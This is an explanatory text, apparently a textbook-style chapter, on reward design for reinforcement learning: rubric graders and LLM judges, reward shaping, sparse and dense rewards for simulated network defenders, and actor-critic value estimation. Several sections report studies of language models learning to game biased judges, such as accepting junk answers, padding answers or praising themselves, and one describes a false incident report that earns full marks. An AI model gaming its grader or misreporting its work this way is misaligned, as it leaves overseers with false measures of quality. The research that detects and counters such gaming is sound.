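| Says the team contacted the users and reset their passwords | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Says the team disabled the site | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Says the team issued a warning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims an action that never happened | −3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
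| Score | | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A judge that sees only the text gives the false report full marks. A judge that also has the team's records scores the two reports equally, because the penalty for a false claim equals the reward for making it. The honest report scores higher only if the judge has the records and the last criterion weighs more than the second. An empty report would score 0.3 because it makes no false claims.

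### How training finds a grader's biases

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation in the grader's scores, such as giving the same report 0.7 on one reading and 0.6 on the next, and it mostly averages out. A biased grader consistently rewards some trait other than quality, such as confident phrasing. The agent receives only the total score, so training reinforces that trait along with quality.

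The training experiments in the rest of this section all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, a model writes several answers to the same task, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight incident reports, each with a true quality of 0.6, and the judge adds 0.2 to the two that call their own investigation thorough. The average score is 0.65, so those two reports are 0.15 above average and the other six are 0.05 below. After the update, the model will call its own work thorough more often, even though all eight reports were equally good.

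A bias affects training only if the agent happens to write something that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues combined these two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

At the start of training, a pattern in the model's answers earns about Npf undeserved rewards per step, where N is the number of answers per step, p is the share of answers that show the pattern, and f is the share of those that the judge wrongly accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1 percent of answers and is wrongly accepted 90 percent of the time earns about 2.3 undeserved rewards per step. A pattern that appears in 4 percent of answers and is wrongly accepted 60 percent of the time earns about 6.1, so the model will probably learn it first.

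The experiments used mathematics problems and judges that sometimes accepted junk, such as a lone "{", as a correct answer. Gaming occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure, but it was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. The reference, a program that checked the final answer, agreed with a hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, but open-ended writing has no reference this reliable.

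However, the researchers had to plant the junk patterns in the starting model. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained one, and no gaming appeared within 300 steps in runs without planted patterns. Gaming occurred only on hard problems, where a junk answer was often the only one in its group to receive a reward. An agent may therefore be most likely to learn a loophole when it can't yet do the task.

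### Two training graders and a panel of three

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on medical and science questions with rubric rewards. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The reference was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel models rejected.

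With GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science.

Across all runs, 36 percent of the disputed credits went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. In another 35 percent, the grader treated something missing from the answer as if it were there, and in 29 percent it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the required one. In the phishing example, the most common mistake would be to give full credit for "contacted the users and reset their passwords" to a report that mentions only the phone calls.

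The panel's members may share errors, so their judgments are not ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of medical and science experts using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives passes and failures equal weight. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, and GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training grader, scored about 80. This test therefore gives no reason to trust the panel over that grader, and it's unclear how many of their disagreements were the grader's mistakes.

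The finding about GPT-4o-mini is better supported. The same panel graded each run throughout, so a constant error in its grading can't explain the rise. The medical model's score on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians, also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. GPT-4o-mini's macro-F1 was about four to six points below the stronger grader's, which suggests that a modest difference in ordinary accuracy can matter a great deal when the grader is used for training.

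The panel models also compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. They chose the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they applied the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, so adding material usually raised the score.

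The verdicts without a rubric aren't ground truth either, because the judges were instructed to treat conciseness as a dimension of quality and to pay special attention to factual errors, and another evaluator might weigh these differently. But the same models reversed their preference when the rubric was removed, so a more capable grader would probably not resolve the conflict.

### Planting a known bias

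Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided some of this uncertainty by planting the bias themselves. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, which could be certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself or a particular format. If the feature was present, the training reward rose by 0.5. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on instruction-following and medical tasks, with one planted bias per run.

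The model exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The researchers counted gaming as starting once the reward had diverged from the rubric score and the feature had spread among high-scoring answers. Gaming started as early as step 68 for blessings in medical answers and as late as step 478 for self-praise in instruction following. Features that already tended to occur in good answers spread sooner, perhaps because rewarding those answers also reinforced the features. The researchers suspect that the model rarely produced the planted feature in the two settings without gaming, which would fit the exposure formula.

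The experiment used the rubric judge's score without the bonus as its reference for answer quality. That judge has its own biases, so a fall in its score doesn't prove that the answers got worse. The experiment still shows that training can discover and amplify a reward for an irrelevant feature, because the researchers set that reward themselves. An outside benchmark suggests that the answers did get worse. The medical model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without any bonus and 42.8 before training.

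They then built an AI agent to identify from the training logs when gaming began. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the score without the bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, formed a hypothesis about the shortcut and narrowed down when the gaming started. The best version was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs with gaming. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed the gaming in three of those runs. All the runs in this comparison involved gaming, so it does not measure false alarms.

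### Rubric Dropout and the two curves

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked what happens when a rubric stays the same throughout training. They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on separate benchmarks and scored its answers with both GPT-4o-mini, for a proxy score, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, for what they call the gold score.

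On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first. The gold score of the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 percentage points. On the science benchmark, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

The decomposition of a judge's score shows how to read these curves. Both judges score the same answers, so true quality cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other:

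proxy − gold = proxy judge's bias − gold judge's bias (plus noise)

A constant gap between the proxy and gold scores may mean only that one judge is stricter, and it can exist before training starts. A widening gap is better evidence that the agent is gaming the proxy, but it can also come from a difference in scale. If the gold judge gave half as much credit for everything, the gap would widen as real improvement raised both scores. Neither a difference in strictness nor one in scale can make the gold score fall while the proxy score rises.

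The gold judge can still be wrong when the curves diverge. Its bias could change as the answers change, for example if it increasingly penalized a style that readers don't mind. Yang, Guo and colleagues acknowledged this and also examined the answers themselves. Late in training, the science model filled its answers with repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every answer ran to the length limit. These changes are visible without a judge, so the conclusion that training against the fixed rubric damaged the answers is fairly secure.

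Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random subset of the criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt face the same subset, so their scores remain comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then pays off only on the steps that include it. These are the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter model, in percent, with the late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria ignored | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
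|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30 percent | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50 percent | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In both subjects, the ordinary run at its peak beat the dropout runs late in training, so a team that can use a gold judge may gain more from stopping early than from dropout. The reward on the training tasks was between 94 and 98 percent in all six runs and would not have revealed the problem.

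The medical gains from dropout are uncertain. The largest was three points, for a model with 4 billion parameters, which scored 26.2 with dropout and 23.2 without it. A second dropout run with the same settings scored only 23.1. The evidence for science is stronger because dropout improved the late gold score at all three model sizes and both dropout rates, although each of those results comes from a single run.

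### What the remedies cost and where they failed

A stronger grader is the most direct remedy, but it is expensive when every answer needs a grade. Yang, Guo and colleagues put the price of their gold judge at 20 times that of the training judge. A grader that is more accurate on ordinary answers can also be easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 97.9 and 93.3 percent. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as a complete answer on 63 percent of problems, and the other did so on 13 percent. Models learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

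Using several graders multiplies the computation needed for grading and helps only if they make different mistakes. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take planted shortcuts, two language-model judges agreed on 93.6 percent of runs. But in 23 cases where the judges agreed and a person had given a clear verdict, the person disagreed with the judges in five. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult cases, so five in 23 is not a general error rate.

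Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show that mistakes shared by several judges can teach a model to withhold answers it knows. They trained models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model could already answer. A strict judge rejected eleven of these correct answers, and the model then said "I don't know" to 98 percent of the questions about other former-state capitals it had known. The two models trained on a majority vote of five judges still did so for 85 and 95 percent of such questions, because the judges doubted the same answers. A panel of judges that doubts an unusual kind of security finding, such as an attack by an employee, might similarly teach an agent to leave it out of its reports.

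Rubric Dropout varies the criteria without requiring extra grading. It failed when it ignored about 60 percent of the criteria, probably because the rest no longer covered everything that matters. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late medical score of 27.0 percent compared with 28.2 percent.

Dropout works less well when two criteria are nearly identical, because one can keep rewarding a shortcut while the other is switched off. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together addresses this, but requires one sorting pass before training. Some criteria should probably never be dropped, such as the penalty for false claims in an incident report. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest such exemptions but did not test them.

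Repairing the rubric before training moves the work to the start. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes a bad answer that satisfies every criterion. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another agent revises the rubric to catch it. For example, an answer that named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia earned full marks under one original rubric. The process runs for up to seven rounds per rubric and requires each criterion to check only one thing, so it would split "contacted the users and reset their passwords" into two criteria.

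The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time on average, compared with 70.1 percent for unrepaired ones. Models trained on them also had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. But the method depends on the judge that confirms the defects. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing an answer for the judge to check, the average fell to 71.7 percent. On one set of difficult chat questions, the repaired rubrics did worse than the unrepaired ones. The repaired rubrics also stay fixed once training begins, so the agent can still exploit any loophole the attacker missed.

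## Deciding when to give reward: sparse, dense and shaped rewards

A rubric grader scores a finished answer once, but a network defender may act hundreds of times before anyone can tell how well it did, so its designers also have to decide when to give reward. A sparse reward is zero except in a few situations, such as when no machine on the network is compromised. A dense reward scores the agent at almost every step, usually by adding up penalties and bonuses for many states and actions.

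Dense rewards are popular because an agent can't learn from a reward it never receives. In MiniCAGE, a simulator of a small company network, the defender chooses among 145 actions at each step. If only one sequence of three actions earned a reward, an untrained agent choosing at random would find it about once in three million attempts. Dense rewards shorten the search by giving the agent small rewards for progress.

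The drawback of a dense reward is that it assigns a value to everything it covers, and these values imply trade-offs that nobody may have intended. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes the reward for CAGE 2, the defense competition on which MiniCAGE is modeled. The defender loses points for machines under the attacker's full control, for restoring a machine, and for any disruption of the operational server, which is the attacker's target. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis point out in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) that one restoration carries the same penalty as leaving an employee's machine compromised for ten steps. Counting that machine alone, the defender gains from restoring it only if the attacker would otherwise have held it for more than ten steps.

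Designers still write rewards of this kind. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) uses a language model to assign reward values to a defender's actions.

### A bonus that pays for intrusions

Suppose the defender of the simulated office network loses one point per step for each machine the attacker controls, and its designers add a three-point bonus each time it removes the attacker from a machine. A defender that keeps the attacker out for all 500 steps scores zero. Another defender lets the attacker take a workstation on every odd step and removes the attacker on every even step. It loses 250 points for the intrusions but earns 750 in bonuses, for a total of 500, so training will favor letting the attacker in.

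Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a similar problem with a simulated bicycle. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Slides from Brown University (2024) give an example from robot soccer, where a bonus for getting the ball can outweigh the reward for scoring.

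### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which behavior is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

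F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent gains by moving to a more promising state and pays for moving back.

For the office network, the designers could set Φ to −3 times the number of machines the attacker controls. Without discounting (γ = 1), removing an intruder still earns 0 − (−3) = 3 points. But letting one in now costs 3 points, so the extra rewards cancel and only the original penalty remains. These are the totals over 500 steps:

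| Defender | Original reward | With a bonus per removal | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the attacker out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the attacker in and removes it 250 times | −250 | 500 | −250 |

The extra rewards also cancel when rewards are discounted. At γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 points when it lets the intruder in. If it removes the intruder one step later, it gains 3 points, which discounting reduces to 2.97.

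A cycle earns exactly zero only if γ is 1 or the cycle starts in a state with zero potential. If the attacker already holds one workstation, removing the attacker and letting it back in earns about 0.06 points. Leaving the attacker in place for the same two steps earns just as much, so the cycle brings no advantage. Bahrpeyma (2026) likewise notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that individual steps in a loop can earn extra reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

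The proof is short. Over three steps, with discounting, the extra rewards add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

When the discounted shaping rewards are added up over T steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). In a task that never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping therefore shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

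Klassen derives the same result for individual decisions. In any state s, shaping lowers the long-run value of every action by Φ(s), so the ranking of the actions does not change.

Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Any bonus that is not potential-based, except one that only rescales the reward, can change the best policy in some task. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to know more about that task to be sure. Curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, are usually not potential-based.

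### What the guarantee leaves out

The final state of an episode needs a potential of zero. This can look odd, because if the attacker has taken nine machines by the time it reaches the database, the defender receives 27 points at the moment of defeat. Those points only cancel what shaping deducted as the attacker took the machines.

Potential-based shaping also preserves any mistakes in the original measure, because it leaves the order of all policies' returns unchanged, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. For example, the original office-network measure scored an early surrender 195 points above a successful defense. Without discounting, shaping would not change that gap.

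The theorem also does not guarantee faster learning, which depends on the potential. The ideal potential would be the true long-run value of each state, but a designer who already knew those values would have little need to train an agent. In one experiment that Klassen describes, an agent crosses a grid and its moves succeed 80 percent of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 roughly estimates the number of moves left, and the potential was the negative of that estimate.

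Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that shaping has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with better value estimates, so the potential is a first guess that experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers methods that store a separate estimate for each state and action, and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

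Some designers also revise the potential during training. The extra rewards still cancel if each one uses the potential of the old state when the agent left it and the potential of the next state when the agent arrived there. They stop cancelling if the training software later updates only one of those two values.

The potential in the office example also requires the simulator's own count of compromised machines. Bates and colleagues consider it an open question whether designers can construct a suitable potential when the defender sees only part of the network.

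### Five rewards in two simulators

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute suspected that the dense rewards common in network defense were producing worse defenders than simple sparse ones. Their workshop paper, *Less is more?* (2025), compared three rewards in one simulator, and the 2026 study extended this to five rewards and two simulators. For each reward and setting, they trained 25 defenders from different random starting points and tested each on 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

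Yawning Titan, the simpler simulator, models a chain of 2 to 50 machines (nodes). The attacker enters at a fixed node and spreads along the chain. It attacks on 90 percent of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan the network or restore a node, and in an extended version it can also place a decoy. MiniCAGE models 13 machines in three zones. The attacker must move from employees' machines through the enterprise zone to the operational server.

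| Reward | Yawning Titan, per step | MiniCAGE, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse bonus | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no machine is compromised and the attacker is still in the employee zone |
| Sparse penalty | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse combined | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Simple dense | −1 for each compromised node | Not tested |
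| Complex dense | −1 for each compromised node, plus charges such as 0.5 for restoring a node | The standard CAGE 2 reward |

Comparing these defenders requires a ground-truth score, which also has to count compromises that the simulator's usual score misses. Within each time step, the attacker and the defender take turns. If the attacker takes a third node and the defender restores it before the step ends, the usual score records only two. The researchers' ground-truth score uses the larger of the two counts:

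score = max(nodes compromised during the step, nodes compromised at its end)

The difference is large when the attacker moves first. Defenders trained with the sparse bonus then earned the maximum of 100 points per episode, as if no node had been compromised, but their ground-truth score was 0.9 compromised nodes per step. No defender could have done better, because the attacker takes a node on 90 percent of steps before the defender can respond.

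### Results in Yawning Titan

The table shows the average number of compromised nodes when the defender could use decoys. The first column of results gives the average over five network sizes and three turn orders: attacker first, defender first and random. When the order is random, the attacker can sometimes act twice in a row.

| Reward | All settings | 50 nodes, attacker first | 50 nodes, random order |
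|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse bonus | 2.69 | 0.90 | 26.98 |
| Sparse penalty | 10.29 | 22.84 | 33.10 |
| Sparse combined | 2.00 | 0.90 | 18.04 |
| Simple dense | 6.29 | 12.53 | 32.39 |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 10.05 | 31.44 |

With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained with the sparse bonus and all 25 trained with the combined reward found the best possible policy. None trained with dense rewards did. When the order was random, which is probably the more realistic test, even defenders trained with the combined reward left more than a third of the 50 nodes compromised. The large networks also have the most influence on the overall averages. With two nodes, every reward except the sparse penalty scored between 0.60 and 0.98, and the complex dense reward slightly beat the combined one.

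The simple dense reward's poor showing is surprising because it penalizes exactly what the researchers wanted to reduce. When the attacker moves first, restoring the newly taken node on every step earns the maximum under both the simple dense reward and the sparse bonus. The agents trained with the dense reward did poorly because they failed to learn this policy, not because they gamed the reward.

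Whether the reward is positive or negative seems to make little difference. In tests with ten nodes, a reward of 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did about as well as the sparse bonus, and a dense reward of +1 per clean node did about as badly as −1 per compromised node.

The size of the rewards may be part of the explanation. Bates and colleagues found that adding a constant to the sparse bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged, could disrupt learning in the standard training software because large errors in the value estimates overwhelmed changes to the policy. Dense penalties, which reach 50 points per step in the largest network, could have caused similar trouble, and the researchers did not tune the training settings. But they found a similar pattern with a different training algorithm. Agents trained with it averaged 1.48 compromised nodes under the sparse bonus and 1.12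 under the combined reward, compared with 3.80 under the simple dense reward and 5.44 under the complex one.

The sparse penalty did worst because it applies only when every node is lost. A defender that keeps one node out of 50 gets a perfect score of zero. When the attacker moved first, defenders trained with this penalty averaged a perfect score with 9.3 nodes compromised. A defender also learns less from the penalty as it improves, because it rarely loses every node.

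### When the sparse reward is hard to reach

The sparse bonus has an advantage in this simulator because even an untrained defender usually receives it early, when the network is still clean. The bonus is sparse because few states earn it, but those states can occur often.

The 2025 paper includes a setting where they don't. If the defender moves first and has no decoys, the network can be clean at the end of a step only if the attacker happens to do nothing, which it does 10 percent of the time. These are the average numbers of compromised nodes in that setting:

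| Network size | Sparse bonus | Simple dense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.06 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 3.91 | 1.76 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 2.88 |
| 50 | 12.68 | 8.30 |

Without decoys, the dense reward performs better in networks of ten or more nodes. Giving the defender decoys reverses this result, because the defender can then stop an attack before it succeeds. With decoys, the sparse bonus produced perfect defense in networks of up to 20 nodes. In the 50-node network, it resulted in 1.36 compromised nodes, compared with 8.42 for the dense reward.

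Adding the penalty for total defeat may also help. In the 2026 paper, agents trained with the combined reward averaged 1.11 compromised nodes across network sizes in the setting without decoys, compared with 5.11 for the sparse bonus alone and 3.10 for the simple dense reward. The paper's separate figure of 14.31 for 50 nodes is inconsistent with the 1.11 average and probably has a misplaced decimal point.

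The two papers are not independent evidence. The 2026 study repeats many of the 2025 figures, including the 12.68 and 8.30 above.

### A better average with a worse tail

In MiniCAGE, defenders trained with the sparse bonus had a slightly better average than those trained with the standard CAGE 2 reward. But an average can hide rare disasters, so Bates and colleagues also reported conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average result in the worst cases. To calculate it, an evaluator chooses a fraction, here 5 percent, and averages the worst 5 percent of results:

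CVaR = average score among results at or beyond the 5 percent threshold

Suppose a defender has one compromised machine in 95 of 100 episodes and 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 in the other five. Its average is 1.15, but its CVaR is 4, the average of those five episodes. A defender that had 1.4 in every episode would have a worse average but a much better CVaR.

The MiniCAGE results show the same kind of trade-off. The last four rows are counts per episode, and "full access" means the attacker gained administrator-level control of a machine.

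| Measure | Sparse bonus | Sparse combined | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines, average | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, CVaR | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Full access to employees' machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Full access to enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
| Restorations by the defender | 66.33 | 75.18 | 85.58 |

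The averages differ little, and the 95 percent confidence intervals for the sparse bonus and the standard reward overlap slightly. The tail is clearly worse for both sparse rewards, and a second training algorithm gave the same pattern. The operational server was disrupted about nine times as often with the sparse bonus as with the standard reward. The combined reward did far worse still, even though it penalizes these disruptions.

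Bates and colleagues nonetheless prefer the sparse defenders, because they mostly confined the attacker to employees' machines. Defenders trained with the standard reward let the attacker into the enterprise zone, one step from its target, because restoring an employee's machine rarely increases the total reward under that scheme. The sparse defenders restored machines less often overall, although their reward did not discourage it.

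Which defender is better depends on how much harm a disruption does. The ground-truth score can't be used to decide, because it counts an employee's laptop and the operational server equally. Per episode, the defender trained with the sparse bonus allowed about 12 fewer instances of full access than the one trained with the standard reward, but 0.25 more disruptions. If all machines matter equally, the standard reward is the better choice when one disruption does more harm than about 47 instances of full access. Disrupting a server that runs a power plant could easily do that much harm.

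Results were also mixed under the CAGE 2 scoring rule. The sparse bonus did better than the standard reward at the median (−0.97 against −1.09 points per step) but worse on average (−1.37 against −0.99).

### A bonus for speed

Rewards can also be sparse for agents that use language models. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a Linux security exercise in isolated practice environments, where a program could check whether the model had succeeded. They had no reliable way to grade partial progress, so the basic reward was +1 for success and −1 for failure. The model had already learned from recorded examples and solved 76 percent of unseen exercises before this training, so it often earned the reward for success.

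Success alone doesn't distinguish an efficient solution from a wasteful one. Normann and colleagues therefore tested two bonuses, both of which applied only to successful attempts. The round bonus was

1 − (rounds used / 20)

where a round is one call to the model, along with any commands it issues. The time bonus worked similarly but measured computing time and was worth at most 0.1 points. With either bonus, every success still scored higher than every failure.

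They trained a model with each combination for 1,000 steps and tested it every 100 steps on 100 attempts at unseen exercises. The table shows success rates in percent for the best checkpoint (the saved version that did best on these tests) and the last one.

| Reward | Best checkpoint, within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint, within 20 rounds | Last checkpoint, within 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50 | 88 | 83 |
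| With round bonus | 80 | 90 | 75 |
| With time bonus | 67 | 90 | 87 |
| With both | 63 | 87 | 79 |

The round bonus made the agent faster, but by the end of training it had lowered success by 8 points, both when added to the basic reward (from 83 to 75 percent) and when added to the time bonus (from 87 to 79 percent). Success on the training exercises stayed high with all four rewards, so the training score would not have revealed the decline.

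Normann and colleagues suspect that the round bonus trained the agent to try familiar solutions before examining the machine. Such haste could earn more reward even if it succeeded less often. Suppose a hasty agent succeeds 75 percent of the time, in two rounds, and a careful one succeeds 90 percent of the time, in 15 rounds. If reward depends only on success, the careful agent's expected reward is higher, 0.8 against 0.5. With the round bonus, the hasty agent's is higher, 1.18 against 1.03. If the bonus were one-tenth as large, the careful agent's would still be higher.

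The round bonus isn't potential-based, because it changes the returns of fast and slow policies by different amounts. The researchers did this deliberately to encourage speed, but it means that Ng and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

The experiment included no other bonus sizes, so it can't show whether the time bonus did better because it measured a better quantity or because it was ten times smaller. Chance alone could also produce an 8-point difference between tests of 100 attempts each. Finding the difference in two separate comparisons makes the effect more believable, but the study appears to include only one training run per reward.

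### The 2026 guidance

In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) offer advice to people who build these simulators, based on discussions at a workshop of 25 specialists from universities, companies and government. They recommend justifying each reward by the defensive goal and using as little shaping as possible. Ideally, only a few states should earn reward, and the agent should be able to reach them. If a sparse reward makes learning too hard on a large network, they suggest starting on a small one and scaling up.

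Bates and Hicks co-wrote the paper that makes this recommendation, and it cites their own two studies, so it is not independent support for sparse rewards. In the 2026 study, Bates and colleagues limit the claim to tasks that begin in or near the desired state. An agent that has to find an unknown flaw or write a working patch starts far from that state, so the result may not carry over.

The advice on evaluation depends less on which reward performs best. Hicks and colleagues recommend training each agent several times, checking how much the results depend on who moves first, and reporting which machines the attacker reached as well as the average reward. The last point matters because the average score in the MiniCAGE results did not show the disruptions to the operational server.

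They also recommend simulating ordinary users, because a defender trained without them may learn to protect the network by disrupting normal work. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moves first, the best policy is to restore a node at every one of the 100 steps in an episode. Neither the sparse bonus nor the ground-truth score measures the disruption to people using the restored machines.

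## Estimating long-run value with a critic

A reward that arrives only at the end of an episode doesn't show which earlier actions led to it. Suppose an agent issues 30 commands to repair a misconfigured server and then passes a hidden test. One command made the repair, most only displayed files, and one deleted a log that an investigator might need. Training that reinforces every action in a successful attempt will reinforce the deletion as much as the repair.

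With enough attempts, such errors mostly average out, because useless commands turn up in failures about as often as in successes. But running many attempts takes a lot of time and compute. A value critic, which learns to forecast future reward, can speed up learning by estimating after each action whether the agent's prospects have improved.

### The temporal-difference error

*Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes an early system of this kind, which learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track. One component chose how to push the cart. Another, the adaptive critic element, learned from the failure signals to evaluate the situation from moment to moment, so a push could count as good or bad long before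 the pole fell. Researchers now call this an actor-critic method, where the actor is the policy that chooses the pushes.

Most such methods evaluate an action with the temporal-difference error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the forecast for the state before the action, r is the immediate reward, V(s′) is the forecast for the state after the action, and γ is the discount factor. A positive δ means the action turned out better than forecast.

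Suppose a defender earns one point on every step that starts with a clean network and nothing on other steps, with γ = 0.9. If a clean network stays clean, V(clean) is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Suppose also that V(one host compromised) is 6. From that state, the defender gets no immediate reward whatever it does:

- If it restores the host, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 6 = +3.
- If it only scans, δ = 0 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = −0.6.

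Scanning leaves the network as it was, but it postpones every future point by a step, and discounting makes those points worth less.

Training uses δ to make restoring more likely and scanning less likely, and it also moves the value critic's estimate by a fraction of δ. If that fraction is 0.1, V(one host compromised) rises from 6 to 6.3 after a restoration or falls from 6 to 5.94 after a scan.

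An estimate of 6 is correct for a defender that restores the host one time in six and otherwise scans, because the average δ is then zero. Once the defender restores the host every time, the correct estimate is 9, and restoring then gives a δ of zero.

### Advantage and the weight of the forecast

The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the expected return from the state in general. The temporal-difference error, δ, estimates the advantage from a single step using V(s′), the critic's estimate of the next state's value, which is called bootstrapping. If the critic wrongly estimates the clean network's value at 5, restoring the host gives a δ of 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5, and training discourages the right action.

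The alternative is to wait for the actual rewards. In the example, they add up to 9 after a restoration, so the estimated advantage is 9 − 6 = +3 whatever the value critic predicts for a clean network. But the actual rewards also depend on luck and everything the agent did later.

In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), John Schulman and colleagues proposed a formula that covers the range between these two methods:

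Â = δ₁ + γλδ₂ + (γλ)²δ₃ + …

Â is the estimated advantage of the first action, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the defender scans and then restores the host, so that δ₁ = −0.6 and δ₂ = +3. The scan's estimated advantage depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Calculation | Estimated advantage of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.6 + 0.45 × 3 | +0.75 |
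| 1 | −0.6 + 0.9 × 3 | +2.1 |

At λ = 1, the intermediate forecasts cancel, leaving the actual return minus V(s), or 8.1 − 6 = 2.1. The scan gets credit for the restoration that followed it. If the forecasts are accurate, the average over many episodes would still be −0.6 at any λ, so a high λ adds noise to the estimates but not bias. A low λ reduces the noise but lets forecast errors affect the policy.

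At λ = 1, the forecast is only a baseline, a number subtracted from the return. Sutton and Barto, quoted in the lecture slides *Being Actor-Critic*, reserve the word "critic" for forecasts used in bootstrapping and write that "only through bootstrapping do we introduce bias". Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) likewise note in *Le Critique* that a badly trained baseline can make the updates noisier but leaves them correct on average.

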